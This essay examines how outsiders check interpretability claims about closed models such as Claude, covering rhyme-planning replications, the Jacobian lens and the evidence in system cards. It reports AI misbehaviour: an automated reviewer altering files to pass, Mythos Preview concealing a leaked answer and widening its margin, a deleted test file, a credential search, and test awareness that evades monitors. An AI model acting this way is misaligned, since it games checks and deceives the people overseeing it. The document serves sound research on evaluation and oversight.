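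Trott tested this framework on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding word or word fragment. He measured them throughout training in four sizes of Pythia model, using nine versions of each that differed only in random seed. In nearly all of them, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their positions varied much more. A claim about when the heads form would therefore carry over to another version of the model, but a claim about a particular head's role might not. Trott ran the models on a laptop, which was possible because the Pythia project had published copies from many points in training.

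### What the critics needed

The material outsiders needed to check a claim varied. For modular addition, a clear description was nearly enough, because the network is small enough for anyone to train. Hase, Makelov and their colleagues needed the weights of existing language models, which they could not have trained themselves. The comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods also used dictionaries that others had trained. Dotsinski and colleagues needed Ortu's prompts to find the fault in them, and had to repair code scattered across several versions of the project before they could run it.

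The critics also needed an incentive to check published work. Stander and Zhong could publish a new explanation, which helps a career more than a report that someone's code doesn't run. In Bai and colleagues' study, a person took more than three hours on average to check each human-written project, even with a checklist. Lan and colleagues mention one attempt to get such checks done, Second Look Research, which aims to produce open replications of safety and interpretability work in one place. Automated reviewers may reduce the work, but in early trials MechEvalAgent sometimes altered the files it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions to leave them alone.

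Zhong's group at MIT and Dotsinski's at the University of Amsterdam chose which published claims to test, and nobody had to decide in advance that they were worth admitting to a private network of experts. Such a network might have made many of the same corrections, since it would presumably have included Nanda, Chan and the DeepMind team, who did a lot of the work. But experts also needed one another's releases. Makelov's team, for example, used a published circuit to tell a sound patch from a misleading one.

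Every language model in these cases had public weights, so the critics could run new experiments without the developer's permission. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have to test claims about it without them.

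## Checking claims made about closed models

Researchers who want to check a finding about Claude usually have to look for the same thing in a model they can download, then work out what a match or mismatch implies about Claude. Outsiders have done this with Anthropic's 2025 claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance, and with its 2026 method for reading which concepts a model is working with.

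### How Haiku writes a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write a rhyming line, it might improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it might choose the last word first and write the line to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

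The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, which the model processes as a token. Features for sounds that rhyme with "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Haiku wrote the first word of its line.

The researchers then turned down the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turned up a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They did this at one position in the text after another and measured how likely Haiku was to end the line differently. The intervention worked only at the newline, several words before the rhyme.

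The planned word also affected the words in between. "Rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

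The injection test shows that Haiku will write towards a word that researchers inject at the newline, but it is weaker evidence of how often Haiku puts a word there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether their cross-layer transcoder had missed the features in the other poems or Haiku had not planned those poems.

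### A stress test on small open models

In September 2026, Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention in *Planning or Improvisation?* on four open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. He used six openly released CLTs and a single consumer graphics card. By his estimate, the models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and the CLTs have 10 to 2,000 times fewer features than Anthropic's.

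Jacopin split the Haiku result into three claims that he could test separately:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the newline, well before the rhyme.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could also be true of a model that improvised its rhymes, since the one sensitive position might be just before the rhyme. The evidence for planning comes from the other two claims.

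The first claim held up. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, and in each the intervention worked at exactly one position. He also reanalysed 444 earlier tests, each pairing a poem with an injected feature. In 247 of them the intervention had a detectable effect, meaning that at its best position it raised the probability of the injected word to more than ten times the typical level for that test. In all 247, the best position was the last one before the rhyme.

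This result is less impressive because random features also had their largest effect at the last position, though that effect was much smaller. An intervention there directly affects the next word, so the position would be sensitive whatever the model was doing. The effect was also strong enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations, where the probability of the injected word reached 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama.

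Jacopin found no effect on the rhyme in any combination at the newline. He also examined every feature active there and found that features for rhyming words were no more common than in the middle of a line.

These poems stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had little left to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline, steered there, and let the models write the whole last line. He collected 8,640 lines, including some without steering for comparison. On Gemma, with one of the CLTs, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 out of 720 attempts, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", ends on the poem's original rhyme.

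By the measure Jacopin chose in advance, steering seemed to help a little, with 38 of the 720 lines ending in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 without steering. But that measure also counted a line that began and ended with "around" as a success. When he counted only lines in which the injected word didn't appear before the end, the result reversed, with 4 successes under steering and 20 without it. He had not planned this recount, and he reports all versions of the count so that readers can choose between them.

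All these tests relied on a CLT, so they could have missed a plan that the CLT didn't capture. Jacopin's last experiment used activation patching instead. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. He copied the model's entire internal state at the newline, at every layer, from one poem into the other and let the model write the fourth line. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the experiment was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4 percent of lines.

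The two newline states differed, so they held some information about how the previous line ended, but Gemma didn't use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin could run this test on only one model because Llama rarely rhymed on poems of this form.

Jacopin says his result limits where the finding applies but does not refute it. He suggests that planning may appear only in models larger than the ones he tested, which is the explanation most favorable to the Haiku claim. The small models may instead plan in a form his tools can't detect, though the patching result makes this less likely. The simplest explanation is that the small models improvise. All three explanations are consistent with the claim that Haiku plans.

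An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise. Anonymous reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't show this, and Jacopin agreed. A reviewer's question about statistical power also led him to rerun the line-writing test on a larger scale, and he discovered that the injected word was simply moving to the front of the line. He also found a mistake in his earlier code, which had read the model's activity at the wrong point in the network. Rhyme features had appeared to be active just before the rhyme, but at the right point they were inactive. He has published the code and data, so others can look for further mistakes.

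### Planning and model size

If planning needs a large model, it should develop as open models get larger. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for this in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped develop attribution graphs, so the study is not independent of the original work. But the models, transcoders and code are public, and they estimate that the experiments take about a day on one data-centre chip.

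They use a stricter definition of planning than most earlier studies. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word. For example, a model that reads "the capital of Texas" may already represent Austin and then write "is Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation of Austin also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

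Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when needed, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models do worse on the "an" sentences, and multiplying the features' activity by five made models that had failed do much better.

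Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme in about 60 percent of ordinary couplets. Switching to the new rhyme is forward planning, but the words the models wrote before it didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had. The models seemed to start the second line without a plan and retrieve the sound from the first line only near the end, when a rhyme was due.

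Jacopin overstates Hanna and Ameisen's findings when he describes their study as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3. His results and theirs agree more closely than that suggests, since neither study found an open model that reliably composes a whole line towards a rhyme chosen in advance. Hanna and Ameisen did see signs of something similar in the larger models. In a few couplets, features for a particular word led the model to write a short phrase ending in that word, such as "in the night".

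*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes to compare models of different sizes. The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, and measured how much more accurate they were at the newline than at the first word of the next line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage at the newline. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. This is only weak evidence that planning grows with scale, because the Gemma model Jacopin studied also held information at the newline that it didn't use for the rhyme.

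Other Haiku findings have transferred to small models more easily. For example, the joint circuit-tracing post of August 2025 also described the path through Texas in Gemma 2 2B, and Hanna and Ameisen consider the circuits for such two-step questions similar in Gemma and Claude. Results from the same open model therefore support the claim about two-step recall in Haiku but not the claim about planning. We would expect this if planning needs more scale than recalling two facts in a row, but also if the planning claim is wrong.

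Jacopin thinks the most useful next step would be to find the smallest model that shows the whole Haiku result, including the features at the newline. Activation patching doesn't need a CLT, so researchers could start the search on any open model that fits their hardware.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's internal activity into a list of words the model is ready to output, immediately or later.

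The method measures what happens when the model's activity changes slightly. Suppose that $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. A small change to it will affect the final layer at that position and at every later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the table of those effects. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

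Here $W_U$ is the part of the model that converts final-layer activity into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word. The logit lens, an older method, applies $W_U$ without $J_\ell$, and its output is hard to interpret in earlier layers.

"J-space" is the researchers' name for the parts of the model's activity that the lens can read. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer, but it seems to hold the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked, Claude said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it kept writing in Spanish. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace in the neuroscience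 theory that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it.

They also call the lens an imperfect tool. Its basic form finds only concepts that a single token can express.

Anthropic kept Sonnet's weights private but released much more than it had for the rhyme claim. It published code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts lenses for several open models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains their replies. Anthropic had sent one of them, Neel Nanda, an early draft, which let him include a replication.

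### Nanda's replication

Nanda and two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 short texts.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept that the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Grouping layers by how similar their contents are | Similar bands of layers, but less clean |
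| Asking the model to keep a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages, and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because the test allowed only one right answer |
| Factual questions with an intermediate step | Seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step |
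| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to a mistake by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

Several of the experiments that gave poor results on Qwen are ones that Nanda had found especially convincing in Anthropic's paper. For example, a model that completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" should first work out France and then Paris. If swapping France for another country changes the answer, that suggests the model used France as a step, unless "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, in which case swapping one partly swaps the other. In Sonnet, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the city over the layers where the intermediate step should matter, which is hard to explain by a shared direction, but in Qwen, swapping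 the city worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many closely related pairs.

His confidence that intermediate steps drive Claude's answers therefore depends partly on Anthropic's experiments, which he could read about but not rerun. He also says he had already suspected that models have a working memory of this kind, and so needed less persuading than a sceptic would.

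Nanda is persuaded by the paper's claims that models store intermediate steps in a shared working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens. He is somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He expects it to suggest explanations for a model's strange behaviour that researchers may have missed. He also expects many false alarms, and doesn't expect the lens to confirm explanations reliably. He has no strong opinion on the claim that the working memory resembles the brain's global workspace.

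He also leaves open whether the J-space has many of the finer properties the paper attributes to it, and he suspects that some won't hold in other models. He is more sceptical of experiments in which the researchers suppressed a concept and then let the model write freely. Suppressing the idea of being tested, for example, may only stop the model from writing the word "test", which could change what it writes next.

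The replication also produced a new finding about ambiguous sentences. After Qwen read one, the lens often displayed Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", each of which is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. When Nanda's team steered Qwen away from these phrases, it became worse at recognising puns and rhymes. Told that a boiled egg every morning "is hard to beat", it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast and missed the joke. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. The team chose the prompts by hand, and removing the phrases from the model's activity instead of steering against them had little effect.

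None of this took much computing power. Nanda's team also tried the lens on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts, which took about an hour on eight data-centre chips. Training a CLT takes far longer, even for a much smaller model. Many more people can therefore check claims about the Jacobian lens, and on much larger open models, which narrows the gap in scale that limited Jacopin.

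### The lens as a detector

Anthropic's researchers suggest the lens as a tool for safety audits, where a natural use would be to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. One outsider tested this and reported the result in a forum post that has not been peer-reviewed. The test used a lens that Neuronpedia hosts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters.

The model answered multiple-choice questions that it found hard to verify, such as counting and finding remainders. Each question included a planted hint pointing to a wrong option. Sometimes the model followed the hint, and sometimes it ignored it and worked out the right answer. The outsider discarded every case where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, then checked whether the lens could distinguish the two groups. The outsider chose a list of telltale words using two wordings of the hint and tested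 the list on three others.

The lens did no better than a simple method that counted words in the model's written answer. The outsider still thought it looked good for generating hypotheses, which is close to Nanda's view, but not yet good enough to use as a detector.

The post covers one small model and one kind of hidden reasoning, and its writer says it doesn't contradict anything in the paper. It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to flaws in the lens. The word count may have done well because the written answers still revealed which group they belonged to, even without mentioning the hint. But the post provides the kind of evidence Nanda wanted more of, because it tests the lens on cases where the researcher already knows the answer.

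Another reader in the same forum discussion noticed that the paper and Neuronpedia's demonstration showed different results. In the paper, when Claude was told not to think about something, the concept often still appeared in its J-space. In the demonstration, Qwen was told not to think about ocean creatures, and none appeared. The person who built the demonstration suggested that this might be because the models and prompts were different, or because the website displays only the top eight words for each layer and position, which could leave out a weaker trace. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without running the same test on Claude.

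### What a test on another model can settle

How much a failed replication should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the failure was anyway. If a claim about a closed model is either true or false, a failure on an open model changes the odds like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{false})}$$

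Suppose a 2-billion-parameter model would fail to plan rhymes 95 percent of the time if Haiku plans them and 99 percent of the time if Haiku doesn't. These numbers are invented, but they fit the evidence that planning grows with scale. A failure would then multiply the odds that Haiku plans rhymes by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. A success would multiply the odds by five, because it would happen 5 percent of the time if the claim were true and 1 percent if it were false. Results from small open models can therefore support claims about large closed models more strongly than they can undermine them.

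Suppose someone ran the same test on an open model as capable as Haiku, with equally good tools, and the test would fail 20 percent of the time if the claim were true and 90 percent if it were false. A failure would then cut the odds that the claim is true by more than three quarters. Open models keep getting larger, but good tools for them are harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen report a lack of open transcoders for large models and little open circuit research on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

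The quality of the tools can matter as much as the size of the model. Across Jacopin's seven combinations, the largest increase in the injected word's probability ranged from about fourfold to ten-million-fold. Someone who tested only a few of them could have concluded that steering barely works or that its effect is dramatic, depending on which they chose. Jacopin attributes the difference to the CLTs rather than the models, but his data can't fully separate the two, because the CLTs for Gemma and Llama came from one supplier and those for Qwen3 from another.

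The results also depended heavily on which feature Jacopin injected. On one Qwen3 model, when he replaced a broad feature with one that more closely matched the target word, the increase grew from 3.5-fold to more than 33,000-fold. For a different rhyme, the broader feature worked better.

Undocumented settings make claims about closed models even harder to check. According to Jacopin, Lindsey and colleagues don't state how strongly they steered in the rhyme experiment or how likely the new ending was before they intervened. In his tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the combination, and any single setting would have misrepresented most of them. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing the missing numbers, without releasing Haiku or its CLT.

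Even a fully documented method may not transfer between models. Jacopin also tried a rhyme-steering method that Jim Maar and colleagues had tested on 23 open models, using their exact settings. On Llama 3.2 3B he got their main result, and the share of rhyming lines fell from 60 to 30 percent. On Gemma 2 2B, steering made the model rhyme more often. Part of the reason may be that Gemma's steering vector was about ten times as long as Llama's, so the same setting pushed Gemma much harder. But the effects still went in opposite directions when he matched the size of the push.

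### Asking the company to run the experiment

Outsiders can also ask the company to run a test on the closed model itself. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic before the Jacobian-lens paper came out. They asked whether concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as the theory predicts for conscious thoughts. In response, Anthropic added analyses showing that when the evidence was ambiguous, Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one reading.

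Some of the questions led to results that fit the theory less well. Claude's performance fell only moderately when it had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. Dehaene and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the limits on Claude's J-space resemble those of human consciousness. Nanda's alternative explanation for the champagne question led to follow-up experiments at Anthropic, which persuaded him.

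This is the only kind of outside test that studies the model the claim is about, and it gave the critics better answers than any open model could. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, ran the experiments and reported the results, so a reader who wants to check them can only look for the same pattern in an open model such as Qwen.

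## Can evidence kept inside a company support a public safety claim?

Dehaene and Naccache questioned Anthropic about the J-space to settle a scientific point, but companies also study their models' internals to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They publish their conclusions in system cards and in longer documents that resemble safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must submit one to their regulator.

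Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is similar. The company argues that the model is unlikely to take actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and it calls the overall risk "very low but not negligible". The model's system card has one section on suppressing the model's internal signs that it was in a test and another on "white-box model diffing", or comparing the internals of different versions.

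### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes more than 30 pages analyzing the model's internals.

The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They also used a newer tool called an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview that they trained to describe the content of the activity at a single token in ordinary English. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may contain invented details, but it counts repeated mentions of a concept, especially at several tokens, as solid evidence that the model represents it.

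Anthropic's researchers used the verbalizer to look for test awareness. A model that internally registers it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, and may not reveal this in its writing. The researchers took transcripts of simulated conversations, removed those that openly mentioned testing, and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies. A language model then graded the descriptions. It found no sign of test awareness in 83.0 percent of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent, and awareness in 7.6 percent, most of it unwritten. The researchers also examined 465 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, with about 2,700 replies, and found unwritten awareness in only seven.

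Anthropic disclosed a lot about this result. It described the filtering, printed four examples, and admitted that a second tool, a probe for test awareness, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. It noted that it had run its internal analyses on early versions of the model. Anthropic did not explain in the card how the researchers trained the verbalizer, though they have since published an account.

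Readers can judge whether the printed descriptions suggest awareness of a test, and a well-equipped group can build a verbalizer for an open model and measure how often it is wrong. But only Anthropic can measure how often a verbalizer is wrong on Mythos Preview. The seven replies from coding work suggest that false alarms are rare, but Anthropic thinks they could be more common in tenser conversations like those in its tests. The four examples don't help much in estimating the error rate either, because the researchers chose cases that both the probe and the verbalizer had flagged.

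Anthropic then tested whether test awareness had made the model's behaviour look better than it was. The researchers computed three directions in the model's activity, corresponding to recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They computed each one by subtracting the model's activity on one set of prompts from its activity on a closely matched set. They then steered an early version of the model away from each direction and repeated the simulated conversations. As a control, they steered with directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

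Under steering, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. No transcript scored higher than 4 out of 10 for deception.

This is better evidence than the count of aware replies, because the researchers intervened and had a control. But the conclusion depends on how much awareness the steering removed. Anthropic steered at roughly the greatest strength that kept the model's output normal, and the model wrote less often about being tested, but some unwritten awareness may have survived. Nanda has raised the doubt about similar experiments that suppressing an idea may only stop the model from writing a word, and it applies here too. A reader can see that the design is sensible but can't try a stronger intervention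 or a fourth direction.

The SAE was more useful for single episodes. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without mentioning the leak, and widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious. Features related to cheating became active after the answer appeared, but no worrying features were active when the model wrote the query. This suggested to Anthropic that the leak was an accident.

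Interpretability is not needed to show the concealment, because the model wrote down its reason for widening the margin. The claim that the leak was an accident depends on an SAE finding nothing, which is weak evidence. In another episode, a model deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader while the SAE showed no feature for one. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that its SAE was too small to have learned the feature. The same limitation could explain why the SAE showed no worrying feature when the model wrote its query.

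### Later system cards, and other companies

Summaries tend to leave out some of these qualifications. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly for a user. The analysis of Mythos Preview was more guarded in at least one case. When that model searched a running program's memory for login credentials, features for security risks were active, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it represented its actions as explicitly wrong. Mythos 5 is a different model, so the stronger claim may be right.

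On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so behaviour that people could see from outside prompted the revision. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to an August risk report for the reasoning.

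OpenAI makes much less use of model internals. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released that September, relies mainly on the model's actions and on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation and used a monitor to look for misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also measured test awareness by reading the chain of thought, and found it in 9.6 percent of Astra's simulated runs and 2.8 percent of Sol's.

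This method misses anything a model doesn't write down, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, and Sol could solve those that take less than 4. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including methods based on internal activity. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, companies will probably rely more on readings of models' internals, which outsiders can't repeat on a closed model.

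Google disclosed less, at least about Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in late 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of that model's card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had named many tests without giving the results. He added that Anthropic's 150-page document also did this in several places.

### Why readers might give private evidence little weight

Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. Mythos Preview was better than earlier trends predicted, so the company had to decide whether AI was already speeding up its research. After interviewing the people involved, it concluded that the gains came from human work. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the passage where Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. This evidence came from interviews rather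 than the model's internals, but readers can't check either kind if the company keeps the details private.

One reason for doubt is that readers don't know how good the test is. The numbers below are an illustration and don't describe any real test. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is unsafe. The company runs a test that 95 percent of safe models pass and 20 percent of unsafe models also pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 5 percent:

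$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.20}{0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 0.05$$

That conclusion depends heavily on what share of unsafe models would pass. If 60 percent would, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. If 95 percent would, a pass leaves the chance at 20 percent. Nobody knows this figure for most readings of a model's internals, because finding it requires a collection of models with known faults.

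A reading of a model's internal features can also be hard to interpret. In the credentials case, Anthropic found a feature for unsafe and risky code and steered the model with it. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model did its task by ordinary means and did not search for credentials. When they turned it up, the model also searched less, because it refused more often. In some other settings, turning such a feature up moderately made the bad action more likely, but turning it up further made it less likely. A reader who learns only that the feature was active therefore can't tell whether the model was about to misbehave or refuse.

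Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. In the same illustration, suppose the company can try five independent versions of the test and report any pass. An unsafe model now has five chances, and the probability that it passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A safe model will almost certainly pass at least once. The chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe is then

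$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.67}{0.2 \times 0.67 + 0.8 \times 1.00} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percent, nearly three times what a reader who believed there was only one test would calculate. With ten versions it would be about 18 percent, which is close to where the reader started.

If the company reported that the model had passed one version and failed the other four, the chance that it was unsafe would be above 99.9 percent, because a safe model would hardly ever fail four times. The reader therefore needs to know the number of attempts and their results, and publishing the code for the version the model passed would not provide that.

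Real analyses are less independent than this because those that use the same SAE share its blind spots, so five attempts would probably inflate the result less. But researchers also have more than five options, because they choose the layer, the features, the steering strength, the threshold and the version of the model. Jacopin's rhyme experiments showed that the steering strength alone can change a result.

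Evidence kept inside a company can mislead even when its researchers are honest. They may check a reassuring result less carefully than a worrying one. The company may also change a model because of what its tools find. Anthropic's researchers monitored Mythos Preview's features throughout its later training and sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed. They state that they never trained the model directly on the feature readings, which would have been a version of "the most forbidden technique". But once a company has fixed the problems a tool detected, a clean reading from that tool is less reassuring, because any problems it can't detect are still there.

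The Mythos Preview card is some evidence against selective reporting, because Anthropic published findings in it that make the model look bad. But the card introduces the flagged training episodes as a few examples "out of many more", and readers don't know how many there were or whether the published ones are typical.

The company is also judging its own product. A developer that has spent a great deal on a model loses money if its safety team finds a reason to delay it, even if everyone on the team is honest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related problem that the AI systems that evaluated the model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique praises the card's honesty and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe, but concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. The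 worry about shared assumptions also applies to the activation verbalizer, because Anthropic made it from a version of the model it was used to examine.

Some private evidence is less worrying than other private evidence. In its tests of Astra's biological abilities, OpenAI used what it called probes to identify questions the model had refused to answer, and counted those refusals as successes. *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the card as saying this gives a "conservative upper bound" on performance. If the probes mistake a wrong answer for a refusal, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which doesn't benefit the company. If they mistake a refusal for a wrong answer, the model looks safer than it is, and counting refusals as successes doesn't prevent that.

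Readers also depend on companies to correct their own mistakes. Three days after publishing its April 2026 report on alignment risk, Anthropic (2026) clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The difference is important to anyone relying on the monitoring, but outsiders would have had trouble discovering the mistake because only the company knew what the testers had attacked.

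### Confidential evidence and drug regulation

People often rely on confidential evidence. Drug companies, for example, give regulators detailed trial data that the public never sees, and most patients take approved medicines without worrying about it.

Published evidence can be less reliable than evidence kept private. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records on 12 antidepressants with the trials published in medical journals. Of the published trials, 94 percent appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA had records of all 74 trials, including failed trials that the journals had not published, and by its analysis only 51 percent were positive.

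Publishing a method doesn't make a company's use of it public. Anthropic published a paper on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits, and then used them privately on Mythos Preview. Outsiders can try the Jacobian lens on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to do, but this doesn't reveal what Anthropic finds when it applies the lens to an unreleased Claude model.

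So publication is neither necessary nor sufficient. But the drug comparison sets a high standard. The FDA learns of trials before they begin, because companies need its permission to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States. It can inspect the clinics, reanalyse the data and refuse approval. No agency has this combination of powers over the internal evidence in a system card.

Drug regulators also know roughly what a trial result means, because statisticians and doctors have argued in public for decades about how trials go wrong. Interpretability has no such record, so a regulator with every file from the Mythos Preview analysis would still not know how often an SAE of that size misses a feature for deception. To find out, people need to test the method on many models, and the previous sections suggest that outsiders do much of this testing. The analogy supports keeping particular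 results confidential if a regulator can see all of them, but it also supports publishing the methods and their error rates.

### Between secrecy and publication

Several arrangements let someone outside the company examine private evidence without making it public. They don't all solve the same problems.

| Route | Can it expose a weak method? | Can it expose discarded results? | Whom readers still have to trust |
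|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with access to internals | Yes, by testing the method on the model | Only if the company also shares its records | The auditor |
| Blind test with a planted flaw | Yes, for flaws like the planted one | No | Whoever plants the flaw and reports the score |
| Outside review of a risk report | Partly, by questioning the company | Only if the reviewer sees unpublished work | The reviewer, and the company for completeness |
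| Embedded evaluator | Yes | Yes, if present during the analysis | The evaluator |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | No | Yes, if the company has to report every planned result | The company, for what it did before it wrote the plan |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs. They said that auditors who can also use the weights, internal activity and gradients can find stronger attacks, study why the model behaves as it does, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to have information about how the developer trained and tested the model. To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting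 them copy the weights.

Recent outside tests gave evaluators much less access. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested it for 10 business days through an API (a way to send requests to a model). METR looked mainly at whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. It worked without payment and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its findings are not evidence for or against Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment is low.

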